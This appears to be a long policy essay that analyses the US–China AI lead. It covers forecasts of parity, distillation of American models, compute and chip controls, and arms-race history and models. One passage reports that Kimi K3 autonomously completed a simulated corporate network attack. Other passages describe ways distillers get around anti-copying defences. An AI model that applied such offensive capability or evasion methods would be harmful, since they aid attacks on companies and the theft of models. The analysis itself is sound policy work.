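The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, predicted in its 2025 edition that a Chinese model would take first place on a broad leaderboard, such as Arena's or Artificial Analysis's, and keep it through routine updates. Kimi K3's first place in coding was too narrow to qualify. When the organisation last updated its page on the prediction, Chinese models had reached Arena's top five, but none had taken and held first place, so the prediction looks wrong. The Next Web writes that American and Chinese models have traded the lead several times since early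 2025, so some Chinese models may have held it briefly, and the prediction does not look absurd.

A brief spell at the top would also be weak evidence of parity. A rival can draw level while its lag stays the same, but only if the leader's best score stands for longer than that lag. This has been rare on Epoch AI's index. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, but Epoch found that no later model had led for much more than three months, and the shortest Chinese lag it recorded was four months. On Artificial Analysis, where Kimi K3 trailed by less than two months, a well-timed release could be enough for a Chinese model to draw level.

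scaling01's forecasts extend past trends and assume that nothing changes them. The same article therefore predicts that China will overtake the United States on one index and never do so on the other. The forecasts for Artificial Analysis already look doubtful. For Moonshot to pass Anthropic by February, it would have to make up 18 points in about three months. The change in the index's method also makes the original forecast hard to score, since scaling01 fitted the trends to the old version. A forecast tied to a commercial index can fail or succeed because the company changes its formula.

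Other predictions are too vague to score. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the technology chief of AiEnsured, told NDTV that what had taken open-weight models ten months now took four, "and soon there won't be a gap at all". The midpoint of the British institute's range for the gap fell from 8 months to 5.5 in about a year. If it kept falling by 2.5 months a year, it would reach zero in the second half of 2028. If it fell by the same proportion each year, it would still be about 2.6 months in mid-2028 and would never reach zero. Two data points are too few to tell which path the gap is following.

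Tom's Hardware expects that China's lag could grow to nine months as Washington restricts Chinese access to advanced chips and American companies make distillation harder. Neither of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 includes parity.

### What a steady lag can predict

If a rival's lag stays the same, it never catches up. Moonshot's lag has barely changed. On a single version of Epoch's index, its Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145.6 in November 2025, 7.9 points behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro from the same month. In April 2026, its Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. Moonshot had gained 6.0 points and the American frontier 5.9, so at that rate Moonshot would need more than 30 years to catch up.

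The 30-year estimate is unreliable because each score is uncertain by several points. Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, for example, runs from 148.4 to 159.3. If the gap had really shrunk by two points in those five months, parity would come around the end of 2027, but if it had grown by two points, parity would never come on that trend. The measurements are good enough to show that Chinese models are behind, but not to show how fast they are gaining, and a parity date depends mostly on that speed.

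A steady lag is much more useful for forecasting thresholds, because adding it to an American model's release date gives an estimate of when China will match that model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Epoch's average lag of about seven months would put a Chinese equivalent in early November, and its full range would run from August 2026 to June 2027. scaling01's trend line gives 7 March 2027, with a range from late December to mid-June. The two central dates are about four months apart, far closer together than "late 2027" and "never".

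The later date also shows that a lag can mean how far behind a rival is now or how long it will take to match a particular model. scaling01 estimated from trends that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, but the same trends implied that China would take 11 months to match Mythos Preview. Past lags are a good guide to future ones only if the rival keeps pace with the leader, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large step.

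A rival's model can reach a dangerous level of capability while still well behind the best American models. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated company network, a task the institutes estimate would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, but the institutes concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended companies on its own if someone gave it initial access.

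All these forecasts assume that American companies continue at full speed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that anyone considering a slowdown should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed.

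## Whether speeding up lengthens the lead

The case for acceleration assumes that extra effort by the leader postpones parity. Whether it does depends on how much of the extra progress the rival can copy. In the basic example, a rival 8 points behind gains 12 points a year against the leader's 10, and catches up in 4 years. If the leader raises its gain to 11 and part of the extra point reaches the rival, the calculation becomes:

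**years to parity = 8 ÷ (12 + share that leaks − 11)**

| Leader's yearly gain | Share of the extra point that leaks | Years to parity | Score at parity | Years until the rival reaches 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 4 | 140 | 4 |
| 11 | None | 8 | 188 | 4 |
| 11 | Half | 5.3 | 159 | 3.8 |
| 11 | All | 4 | 144 | 3.7 |

If everything leaks, the leader does all the extra work and gains no time. Any leakage also means the rival reaches a fixed threshold sooner. If a score of 140 is enough to cause a catastrophe, the rival reaches it about two months sooner with half leakage and nearly four months sooner with full leakage.

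Leakage usually takes time, which helps the leader. In the earlier example based on Gan's model, where diffusion closes half the gap each year, the gap settled at 4 points when the leader gained 10 points a year. If the leader gains 11 points a year instead, the gap settles at 6, and the lead grows from about five months to six and a half. The lead then stops growing, and the leader has to keep up the faster pace to hold it.

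### How Chinese companies copy American progress

Chinese companies can read published research, hire people who know what worked, steal models, or wait for prices to fall. ChinaTalk points out that American companies pay a premium for the newest training data, which suppliers often sell to more buyers at far lower prices a few months later.

Knowing that something is possible also helps a rival reproduce it, as it helped the Soviets after Hiroshima. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

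Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, gets the most attention. The developer can target particular skills by choosing what to ask the stronger model (CNAS, 2026). Distillation also saves compute by skipping much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successes. Such methods now take more than half of American companies' compute, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

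The gains from distillation vary a great deal by skill. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls them "very jagged" and says they are largest for companies that lack their own way of training a skill. It adds that most distillation is fairly benign work, such as cleaning up existing data.

Some knowledge also flows from Chinese labs to American ones, including techniques for using chips efficiently. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of its early training data. The effect of leakage on the lead therefore depends on the net flow.

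### What copying is worth in months

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated the American lead and how much distillation shortens it. According to ChinaTalk, IFP starts from the top American labs' compute advantage over Chinese labs, which is roughly 16 to 1 even counting chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP infers that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation.

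IFP based the distillation figure partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. Such experiments show that a small model can learn a lot from a large one made by the same company. They are much weaker evidence of how many months a large Chinese model gains from distilling Claude or ChatGPT, because that model is already closer in ability to the one it learns from, and its developer sees less of the other model's reasoning. ChinaTalk itself describes the evidence as scarce.

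The remaining 6.5 months are close to the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured, but this apparent confirmation depends on the compute ratio. A sixteenfold ratio is four doublings, so IFP's estimate implies that each doubling accounts for about 3.25 months, if all doublings count equally.

Other estimates of the ratio are lower. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI compute at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. Parrack puts the US advantage at about nine to one. A later IFP report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), puts it at ten to one. The table applies the same three and a quarter months per doubling to each ratio.

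| Source of the ratio | US compute advantage | Lead it should give | Months left for copying to explain, given a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve, in Just Security | 5.3 times | 7.8 months | 0.8 |
| Parrack | 9 times | 10.3 months | 3.3 |
| Fist and colleagues | 10 times | 10.8 months | 3.8 |
| IFP, in ChinaTalk | 16 times | 13 months | 6 |

The first three ratios compare countries and the last compares labs, so they can all be right. But copying could explain anywhere from less than one month to six months of Chinese progress, depending on which ratio best predicts the lead.

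Fist and colleagues give a higher figure. They say that ending distillation could add about seven months to a lead of eight, for a total of 15, which is more than the 13 that IFP expected from a larger compute advantage. They attribute the seven months to "a US industry estimate", and the industry wants the government to stop distillation. Saif Khan, a co-author, was more cautious, telling Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. The newspaper put the gap at three to six months, so ending distillation would add somewhat less than that.

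IFP's figures also suggest that if the United States doubled its compute and China's stayed the same, the lead would grow by about three and a quarter months, before accounting for copying. If China still recovered half of the lead by copying, the net gain would be about seven weeks. Ending distillation would add 6.5 months and require no new data centres.

### How much of the lead a slowdown would cost

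ChinaTalk's December 2026 study examines what would happen if the United States slowed down instead. In its first scenario, the government restricts what labs can use, such as compute or AI for automating research. ChinaTalk expects this to shrink the lead substantially but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last.

On IFP's figures, if American labs gave up half their compute, their compute advantage over China would fall from 16 times to 8, and the lead from compute would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If copying let China recover half of that lead, 4.9 months would remain. If copying were still worth a fixed 6.5 months, 3.25 would remain. The labs would therefore lose between a quarter and half of their present 6.5-month lead, assuming China added no compute in the meantime.

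Ordinary safety rules would shorten the lead far less. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete proposals would affect the race by perhaps 1 to 2 percent. If that meant losing 2 percent of American compute, the lead would shrink by about three days.

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, labs keep developing models at full speed but test them for longer before releasing them. Suppose an American lab finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a Chinese lab that relies on copying matches it in September. The American lab's true lead, counted from when it finished the model, is eight months. If it holds the model back until September, the Chinese lab can't start copying it before then and matches it the following March, so the true lead grows to 14 months.

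A Chinese lab that does not need to copy would still finish in September. The true lead would stay at eight months, but both models would come out at the same time and public rankings would show them as equal. Longer testing could therefore set off a false alarm about China catching up.

Delaying releases does not slow the growth of capabilities inside American labs, so ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing. Delays would also do little about an accident with an unreleased model. The labs would lose some revenue, although ChinaTalk thinks much of that revenue would not necessarily go to Chinese companies.

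### From 3.5 times the compute to 1.9 times the speed

Parrack's argument that the United States has room to pace itself starts with the speed of research. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. It can use the extra compute to run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some will duplicate work or have to wait for earlier results. Parrack therefore estimates that the American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast if the two labs have equally capable models.

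These numbers fit a square-root rule, since the square root of 3.5 is about 1.87. Under that rule, a lab needs four times the compute to double its speed. An American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's speed using 29 percent of its own compute. If it instead used twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab, as Parrack suggests, it would work about 1.4 times as fast and have 43 percent of its compute left for safety and security.

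The rule is an assumption that can be checked only loosely against the record. If American labs had worked 1.9 times as fast as Chinese labs since 2023, and Chinese labs had copied nothing, China's lag would have grown by nearly six months every year. It did not, so either the American speed advantage was smaller or copying supplied almost half of Chinese progress.

Parrack also considers whether China could pool its compute when the United States could not. If four Chinese labs of equal size merged, the new lab would have four units of compute to the American lab's 3.5, and the American lab would lose its advantage in research speed. The United States would still have far more compute for deploying AI. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much.

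Trying to go faster may not speed up the leader. Parrack notes that OpenAI lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace could get the leader just as far in the same time if it prevented enough of these setbacks, though nobody has shown that it would.

| Figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| China's average lag by public release | 7 months | Measured from test scores |
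| US compute advantage | 5 to 16 times | Estimated, with different definitions |
| Lead that 16 times the compute should give | 13 months | Extrapolated from past progress |
| Months that distillation recovers | 6.5 | Inferred from scarce evidence |
| Research speed from 3.5 times the compute | 1.9 times | Assumed relationship |
| Share of extra American progress that leaks | Unknown | Not measured |

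Whether acceleration works depends on the unknown in the last row. IFP's figures suggest that China has closed about half of the lead it would otherwise face, but the next advance could leak more or less than past ones. mtslive's *America First* suggests that slowing American labs alone might slow both countries, but calls this speculation. It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from American models.

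### American accusations and Chinese replies

The best data on distillation are counts of messages. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax. In September Anthropic accused five companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of them, according to ChinaTalk, and targeted skills in software engineering and long tasks.

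These counts come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter. Even if they are exact, they show how hard Chinese companies tried to copy but not how much they learned. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before restricting it.

The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a steady lag of a few months is better explained by a cycle of distilling and releasing than by independent research. The pattern fits that explanation, but there would also be a steady lag between two countries that improved at the same speed without copying.

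China has rejected the accusations and promised "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware. Several leading Chinese labs also deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, points to a double standard, observing that Washington calls it fair use when American labs train on the world's writing but a "malicious attack" when Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models. This is a good objection to the legal and moral case against distillation, but it doesn't change how many months China gains.

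Some of the best evidence that copying matters comes from ByteDance, whose founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang thought distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to surpass Claude. Another report said that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House, so its motives were probably mixed. If Zhang is right, a rival that depends on copying may stay close behind without ever overtaking the leader, and the leader has less reason to fear a slowdown.

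### Whether AI research makes an early lead grow

Anthropic expects the American advantage to compound, partly because better models help build their successors. A small lead today could become a large one, which would be a strong reason to speed up now.

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, which is evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR thought that AI's own research probably accounted for most of the increase. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 percent between March and October. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of the time at writing code to run finished models,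 and OpenAI says humans remain central.

Faster research does not necessarily lengthen the lead. Suppose that in the basic example each side's research doubles in speed once it has a model that scores 120. The leader gets there in two years, and the rival four months later. During those four months the gap grows from 4 points to 6.7. But the rival then gains 24 points a year against the leader's 20, and still catches up at the end of the fourth year, when both score 160 instead of 140.

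The result changes if the rival has too few chips to make full use of its AI researchers. If they made its research only 1.5 times as fast, it would gain 18 points a year against the leader's 20 and would never catch up. The compounding argument depends heavily on the compute advantage, or on the leader doing something decisive during its four months ahead. A single theft could also erase the lead. Fist and colleagues say that well-resourced states can already steal the files that make up a trained model, and that AI companies cannot yet prevent it.

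### Whether defences can stop distillation

If American companies could stop the leakage, speeding up would gain them more time. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Hindustan Times reports that the defences might cost the company 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. OpenAI says testers trying to recover its models' hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 percent of the time, down from 54 percent.

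Cutting the data Chinese companies can collect by 99 percent would not necessarily cut what they learn by 99 percent. If the cut applied to the 180 million messages, 1.8 million would remain, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Copying a frontier model takes far more data than that experiment used, but a company that can collect less will presumably concentrate on the most useful messages.

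Distillers also have ways around the defences. ChinaTalk describes a grey market in which resellers offer access to Claude through foreign addresses, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. A model's coding ability is especially hard to protect, because customers need to see the code it writes and many of the steps it takes, and a distiller can check the code by running it.

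Companies can hide only so much without making their products worse. Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, model this as a contest between a company that must keep its model useful and a copier that adapts to the company's defences. The outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) concludes that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil.

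Successful defences against distillation might also affect some Chinese companies much more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs depend on distillation most, because labs inside large technology companies can train on data from the parent company's other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not publicly caught the large companies distilling. The later accusation against Alibaba weakens that evidence, but a company that distils heavily could still manage without it.

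### What chip controls add to the lead

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that US export controls make compute about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies, so a fixed budget buys about five-eighths as much. Under IFP's rule that each doubling of compute is worth three and a quarter months, this adds roughly two months to the US lead, before accounting for any copying. The full effect is probably larger, because this estimate leaves out any chips that Chinese companies wanted but could not buy at any price.

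Export controls could limit China's computing power much more if they had fewer gaps. IFP estimates that the United States has a 50- to 100-fold advantage over China in producing AI compute, but only about a 10-fold advantage in usable compute. Some of the difference comes from smuggling and rented chips. The US government has also approved sales of powerful chips such as Nvidia's H200, and IFP says the government does not enforce rules against foreign factories making chips for suspected Chinese front companies. The White House has asserted that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand.

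By the same rule, raising the usable compute advantage from 10 times to 100 would add almost 11 months. Adding the present lead of eight months and seven more from ending distillation gives about 26 months, consistent with Fist and colleagues' best case of more than two years. This total depends on both policies working almost perfectly and on past trends holding at compute ratios nobody has observed.

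If the controls failed instead, the lead could shrink quickly. A compute advantage of only four times would give the United States a 6.5-month lead, and distillation could close that entire gap if it helps as much as IFP thinks.

By late November 2026 there were signs that tighter controls were working. The Commerce Department had restricted how Asian data centres rent chips to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu AI had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips. This evidence is early, and the delay could also reflect ordinary technical trouble. But the reported cause was a restriction on a rival's supply, while the American companies' own progress was also giving Chinese labs stronger models to copy.

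## How rivals respond to acceleration

A leader that speeds up can help its rival even if nothing leaks, because it gives the rival a reason to work harder. If the rival speeds up by as much as the leader does, the leader gains no time. The case for acceleration therefore depends on how strongly rivals react.

### Richardson's arms-race equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, began working on the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. He described an arms race between two countries with a pair of equations:

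**yearly change in x = ky − αx + g**

**yearly change in y = lx − βy + h**

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of arms. k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, and α and β measure how much the burden of its own arms slows its buildup. g and h, which Richardson called grievances, are what each country would add regardless of anyone's arms, and they are negative if the country is content.

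*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, derives the condition under which the arms race stabilizes. If α × β is greater than k × l, both countries' arms approach a fixed level. If α × β is smaller and both countries have grievances, their arms grow without limit.

Suppose both countries start with 20 units, α and β are 1, and g and h are 10. The leader then speeds up, which raises g to 16. The table shows the result after five years.

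| | Stable case (k and l = 0.5) | Runaway case (k and l = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Each country if the leader does not speed up | 20 | 140 |
| Leader if it speeds up | 28 | 167 |
| Rival if the leader speeds up | 24 | 165 |
| Lead | 4 | 2.7 |

In the stable case, the leader adds 8 units and gains a lead of 4. The lead would have been 6 if the rival had stayed at 20. In the runaway case, the leader adds 27 units and gains a lead of less than 3, and both countries are far more heavily armed.

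Richardson tested the equations on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary before the First World War. He found that their combined spending behaved as if £195 million a year were a neutral level. The excess over that level, in millions of pounds, was about 4 in 1909, then 10, 20, 44 and 94 in the years to 1913. It roughly doubled every year, as in a runaway race.

The fit is impressive, but Richardson had only five years of data and chose the neutral level to fit them. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, adds that spending can grow in the same way if each country responds to its own arms industry, or if both respond to a third country. Richardson called the equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". They are most useful for showing that a country can lose much of what it gains by speeding up,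 even if its rival has no aggressive aims.

### The naval scare of 1909

Before the First World War, Britain openly declared how it would react to its rivals' arms. Its "two-power standard" called for the Royal Navy to have more modern battleships than the next two navies combined. By 1909 this meant counting dreadnoughts, the fast, heavily gunned battleships Britain had introduced in 1906, and the similar battle cruisers.

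In late 1908 the Admiralty received reports that Germany had secretly ordered ships ahead of its published timetable and was already collecting materials for them. The British had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, against 18 of their own. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, they now thought Germany would probably have 17 and might have 21. The Spectator (1909) reported that Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, went further in Parliament. An American newspaper printed Berlin's reply under the headline *Englishmen Were Unduly Alarmed*.

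| Forecast | Date | German dreadnoughts |
|---|---|---|
| British forecast before the scare | Spring 1912 | 13 |
| British forecast during the scare | Spring 1912 | 17, possibly 21 |
| Balfour | July 1912 | At least 21, possibly 25 |
| German navy | Autumn 1912 | 13 |
| **Actual** | **Spring 1912** | **9** |
| **Actual** | **Autumn 1912** | **13** |

The Admiralty had evidence of how much Germany could build. Its attaché in Berlin, Commander Philip Dumas, had toured the German shipyards in 1906 and calculated that six of them could each finish a large battleship within two years. Krupp, which made the guns, was also expanding its works. The forecast was wrong because Germany did not use all the capacity that analysts credited it with, as was also the case with the Soviet Bison bomber.

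The Admiralty asked for six new ships, and ministers who wanted to save money offered four. After a public campaign with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", the government settled on eight, compared with two the year before. Five of the eight were not ready until after 1912, the year used to justify the acceleration. Britain also turned out not to need the acceleration for that year, since the 18 ships it already expected to have would have been twice Germany's nine.

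Germany kept building but did not rush to match the British programme. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Germany began three ships in 1909–10 and Britain began ten. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, offered to accept a ratio of three German ships to four British, which was closer to parity than Britain would allow. A new German navy law added three battleships in 1912, but it followed a confrontation with Britain and France over Morocco, so it is hard to tell how much the British ships influenced it. In *England and the German Fleet*, part of his memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) treated the Moroccan crisis of 1911 as the most unfortunate event in relations between Germany and Britain.

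Britain kept its lead in the Anglo-German naval race. The International Churchill Society (2015) counts 29 British capital ships launched during the race and 17 German ones, although Germany's naval budget nearly doubled while Britain's rose by just over 40 percent. This is fairly good evidence that a richer leader can outbuild a rival without the rival's response cancelling the gain. But Germany also had to pay for a large army and was running short of money, so a rival with more to spare might have reacted more strongly.

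### The hydrogen bomb

After the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted a crash programme to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers for their opinion. These advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, reported on 30 October that none of them supported giving the weapon high priority.

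The committee thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. But only a full test could show whether a design would work. The bomb would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, and its main use would be to destroy cities.

The majority also answered the argument that the Soviets might build one first. They said an American programme would not deter the Soviets from trying, and that if the Soviets used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The six members in the majority therefore wanted an unconditional commitment never to build it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it, and thought the United States would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge.

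The committee supported some acceleration. It recommended more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield and an urgent study of how to produce more bomb fuel. It argued that the United States could meet the Soviet threat without this particular weapon.

On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead. By the usual account, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. His answer did not address the committee's main point, that a Soviet hydrogen bomb would not leave the United States defenceless.

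The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov joined a group working on the hydrogen bomb in 1948, well over a year before Truman's decision. In his memoirs, Sakharov wrote that Stalin and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the project, understood the weapon's potential and that nothing could have dissuaded them from building it. He thought they would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have tried to exploit it.

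Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside, but he was a young physicist inferring what Stalin would have done. His account is better evidence that the Soviets would have continued than that they would have kept the same pace. According to a history by the Soviet weapons designer German Goncharov, the government issued a major order for hydrogen bomb work on 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement. The timing suggests that the announcement may have added urgency to an existing programme.

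The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviets tested a comparable one in November 1955. The American lead was three years, compared with four for the atomic bomb. However, the Soviets had also tested a smaller bomb in August 1953 that got part of its energy from fusion. If that test counts, the American lead was only nine months.

The weapons physicist Herbert York later judged the committee's advice basically correct in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. In November 1952 the United States also tested an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons, more powerful than the Soviet bomb of August 1953, so it could probably have waited for proof of Soviet progress without becoming defenceless. But if Sakharov was right, waiting would not have persuaded Stalin to stop.

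A rival that ignores what the leader does poses a problem for both sides of the argument. The leader can speed up without provoking a response, but it cannot get the rival to slow down by slowing down itself.

### Action and reaction in missile building

Robert McNamara gave the best-known statement of the opposite view in September 1967. He argued that when either superpower built up its nuclear forces, or even seemed able to, the other was bound to respond, and that this "action-reaction phenomenon" drove the arms race. The missile gap fitted his description, since the United States had built up partly in response to Soviet missiles that did not exist.

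Albert Wohlstetter disagreed. He showed that American officials had often underestimated Soviet missile deployments. He also pointed out that American spending on strategic weapons, adjusted for inflation, had fallen since the early 1960s while the Soviet force grew. Harold Brown, then defense secretary, made the same objection in 1979: "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build."

Neither pattern establishes whether one side was reacting to the other. Weapons take years to develop, so the Soviet build-up of the late 1960s could have been a delayed response to the American one of 1961. Governments also react to what they expect, so if Soviet leaders started building because they foresaw an American programme, the Soviet build-up could appear in the data before the American one.

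Statistical studies have not found a dependable rule for how rivals respond to each other's military spending. Smith concludes that evidence of any stable relationship between rivals' spending over time is limited. India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. The results also depend on how researchers measure spending and which other factors they include, so they can easily keep adjusting a model until it gives the answer they expect.

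Some researchers, including Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, reject the idea of action and reaction altogether. Senghaas thought the histories of individual weapons showed countries following their own internal priorities. Rejecting the idea entirely probably goes too far, since Britain's two-power standard was an explicit rule for reacting to other navies. But his argument is a good reason not to assume that countries will react as strongly in one race as they did in another.

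### Racing by cutting safety

Richardson's equations don't account for accidents caused by the technology itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus "enmity". If enmity is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

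Suppose two such enemy teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and each knows the other's. The weaker team can reach a score of 1.2 by abandoning all precautions. The stronger team can match that score with a safety level of no more than 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If its capability were 1.8, it could match the score with a safety level of 0.6, and the risk would fall to 40 percent.

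The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table applies the model's formulas to two teams whose capabilities can fall anywhere up to the maximum shown.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

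Teams that know only their own capability take large risks if they are weak, but a weak team can win only if the other is weak too. When teams also know each other's capability, even two strong teams take large risks if their capabilities are close. An accurate estimate that a rival is about to catch up could therefore make a race more dangerous. The last row shows that such information can instead make the race safer when the teams are less hostile.

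The model assumes that the better score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck:

**chance that the leader wins = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))**

Here exp means 2.718 raised to the power in brackets, and the lead is the difference in scores. The number m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 73 percent if m is 10, and more than 99 percent if m is 50.

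Cutting corners gains little in a race that depends mostly on luck, so states take fewer risks. Such a race is usually safer when states know each other's capabilities, because a state that learns it is far behind stops trying so hard. In the main example, this knowledge becomes harmful only once m rises above about 6, when a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. Publishing an estimate of the gap between the United States and China could therefore reduce or increase the danger, depending on how much a small lead matters.

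Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap as an example of the harm secrecy can do. They suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. Disclosure might have reduced the pressure, but the American build-up outlasted the missile gap.

Both models fix each side's capability at the start, so a side can go faster only by cutting safety. They therefore don't directly test whether a leader should buy more chips or hire more researchers. Both also assume that each side calculates its best choice correctly and knows how hostile the race is and, in the later model, how decisive it is.

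Even the value of a longer lead depends on such assumptions. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a large lead lets the winner be careful. But in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard that is capable enough and hostile enough to the leader may use a dangerous technology before making it safe. A long lead could then increase the danger by making the laggard more desperate.

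### Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international way of pacing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* says that everyone might be safer if the labs slowed down together, but any lab that slows down alone risks defeat.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Whether this holds for AI depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose a disaster leaves everyone with 0. If there is no disaster, a side gets 100 if it races alone, 70 if neither side races, 50 if both race and 20 if only its rival races. The table gives the average value of each choice.

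| Rival's choice | One's own choice | Low risk (10% if one races, 20% if both do) | High risk (40% if one races, 60% if both do) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Race | 90 | 60 |
| Holds back | Hold back | 70 | 70 |
| Races | Race | 40 | 20 |
| Races | Hold back | 18 | 12 |

When the risk is low, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer joint restraint. When the risk is high, each side does better by holding back as long as the other does too. Both then need reliable evidence of what the other is doing, and a false alarm that the rival is racing could start the race. Rendall and colleagues believe that the dangers of superintelligence give both countries a vital interest in avoiding a race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

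A rival that is losing can also attack the leader's project instead of speeding up. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that China would probably detect an American superintelligence project from its energy use, supply chains and researchers' activity, and might attack to stop it. China would have less reason to attack if it thought it had a good chance of winning, but that would require a dangerously close race.

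War games have produced similar conflicts. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on several years of running Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. Strong safety efforts often failed because a trailing state started a conflict to stop its adversary from locking in power. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and the companies as less careful than either. These results show how people imagine a race could go wrong, but they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders would do.

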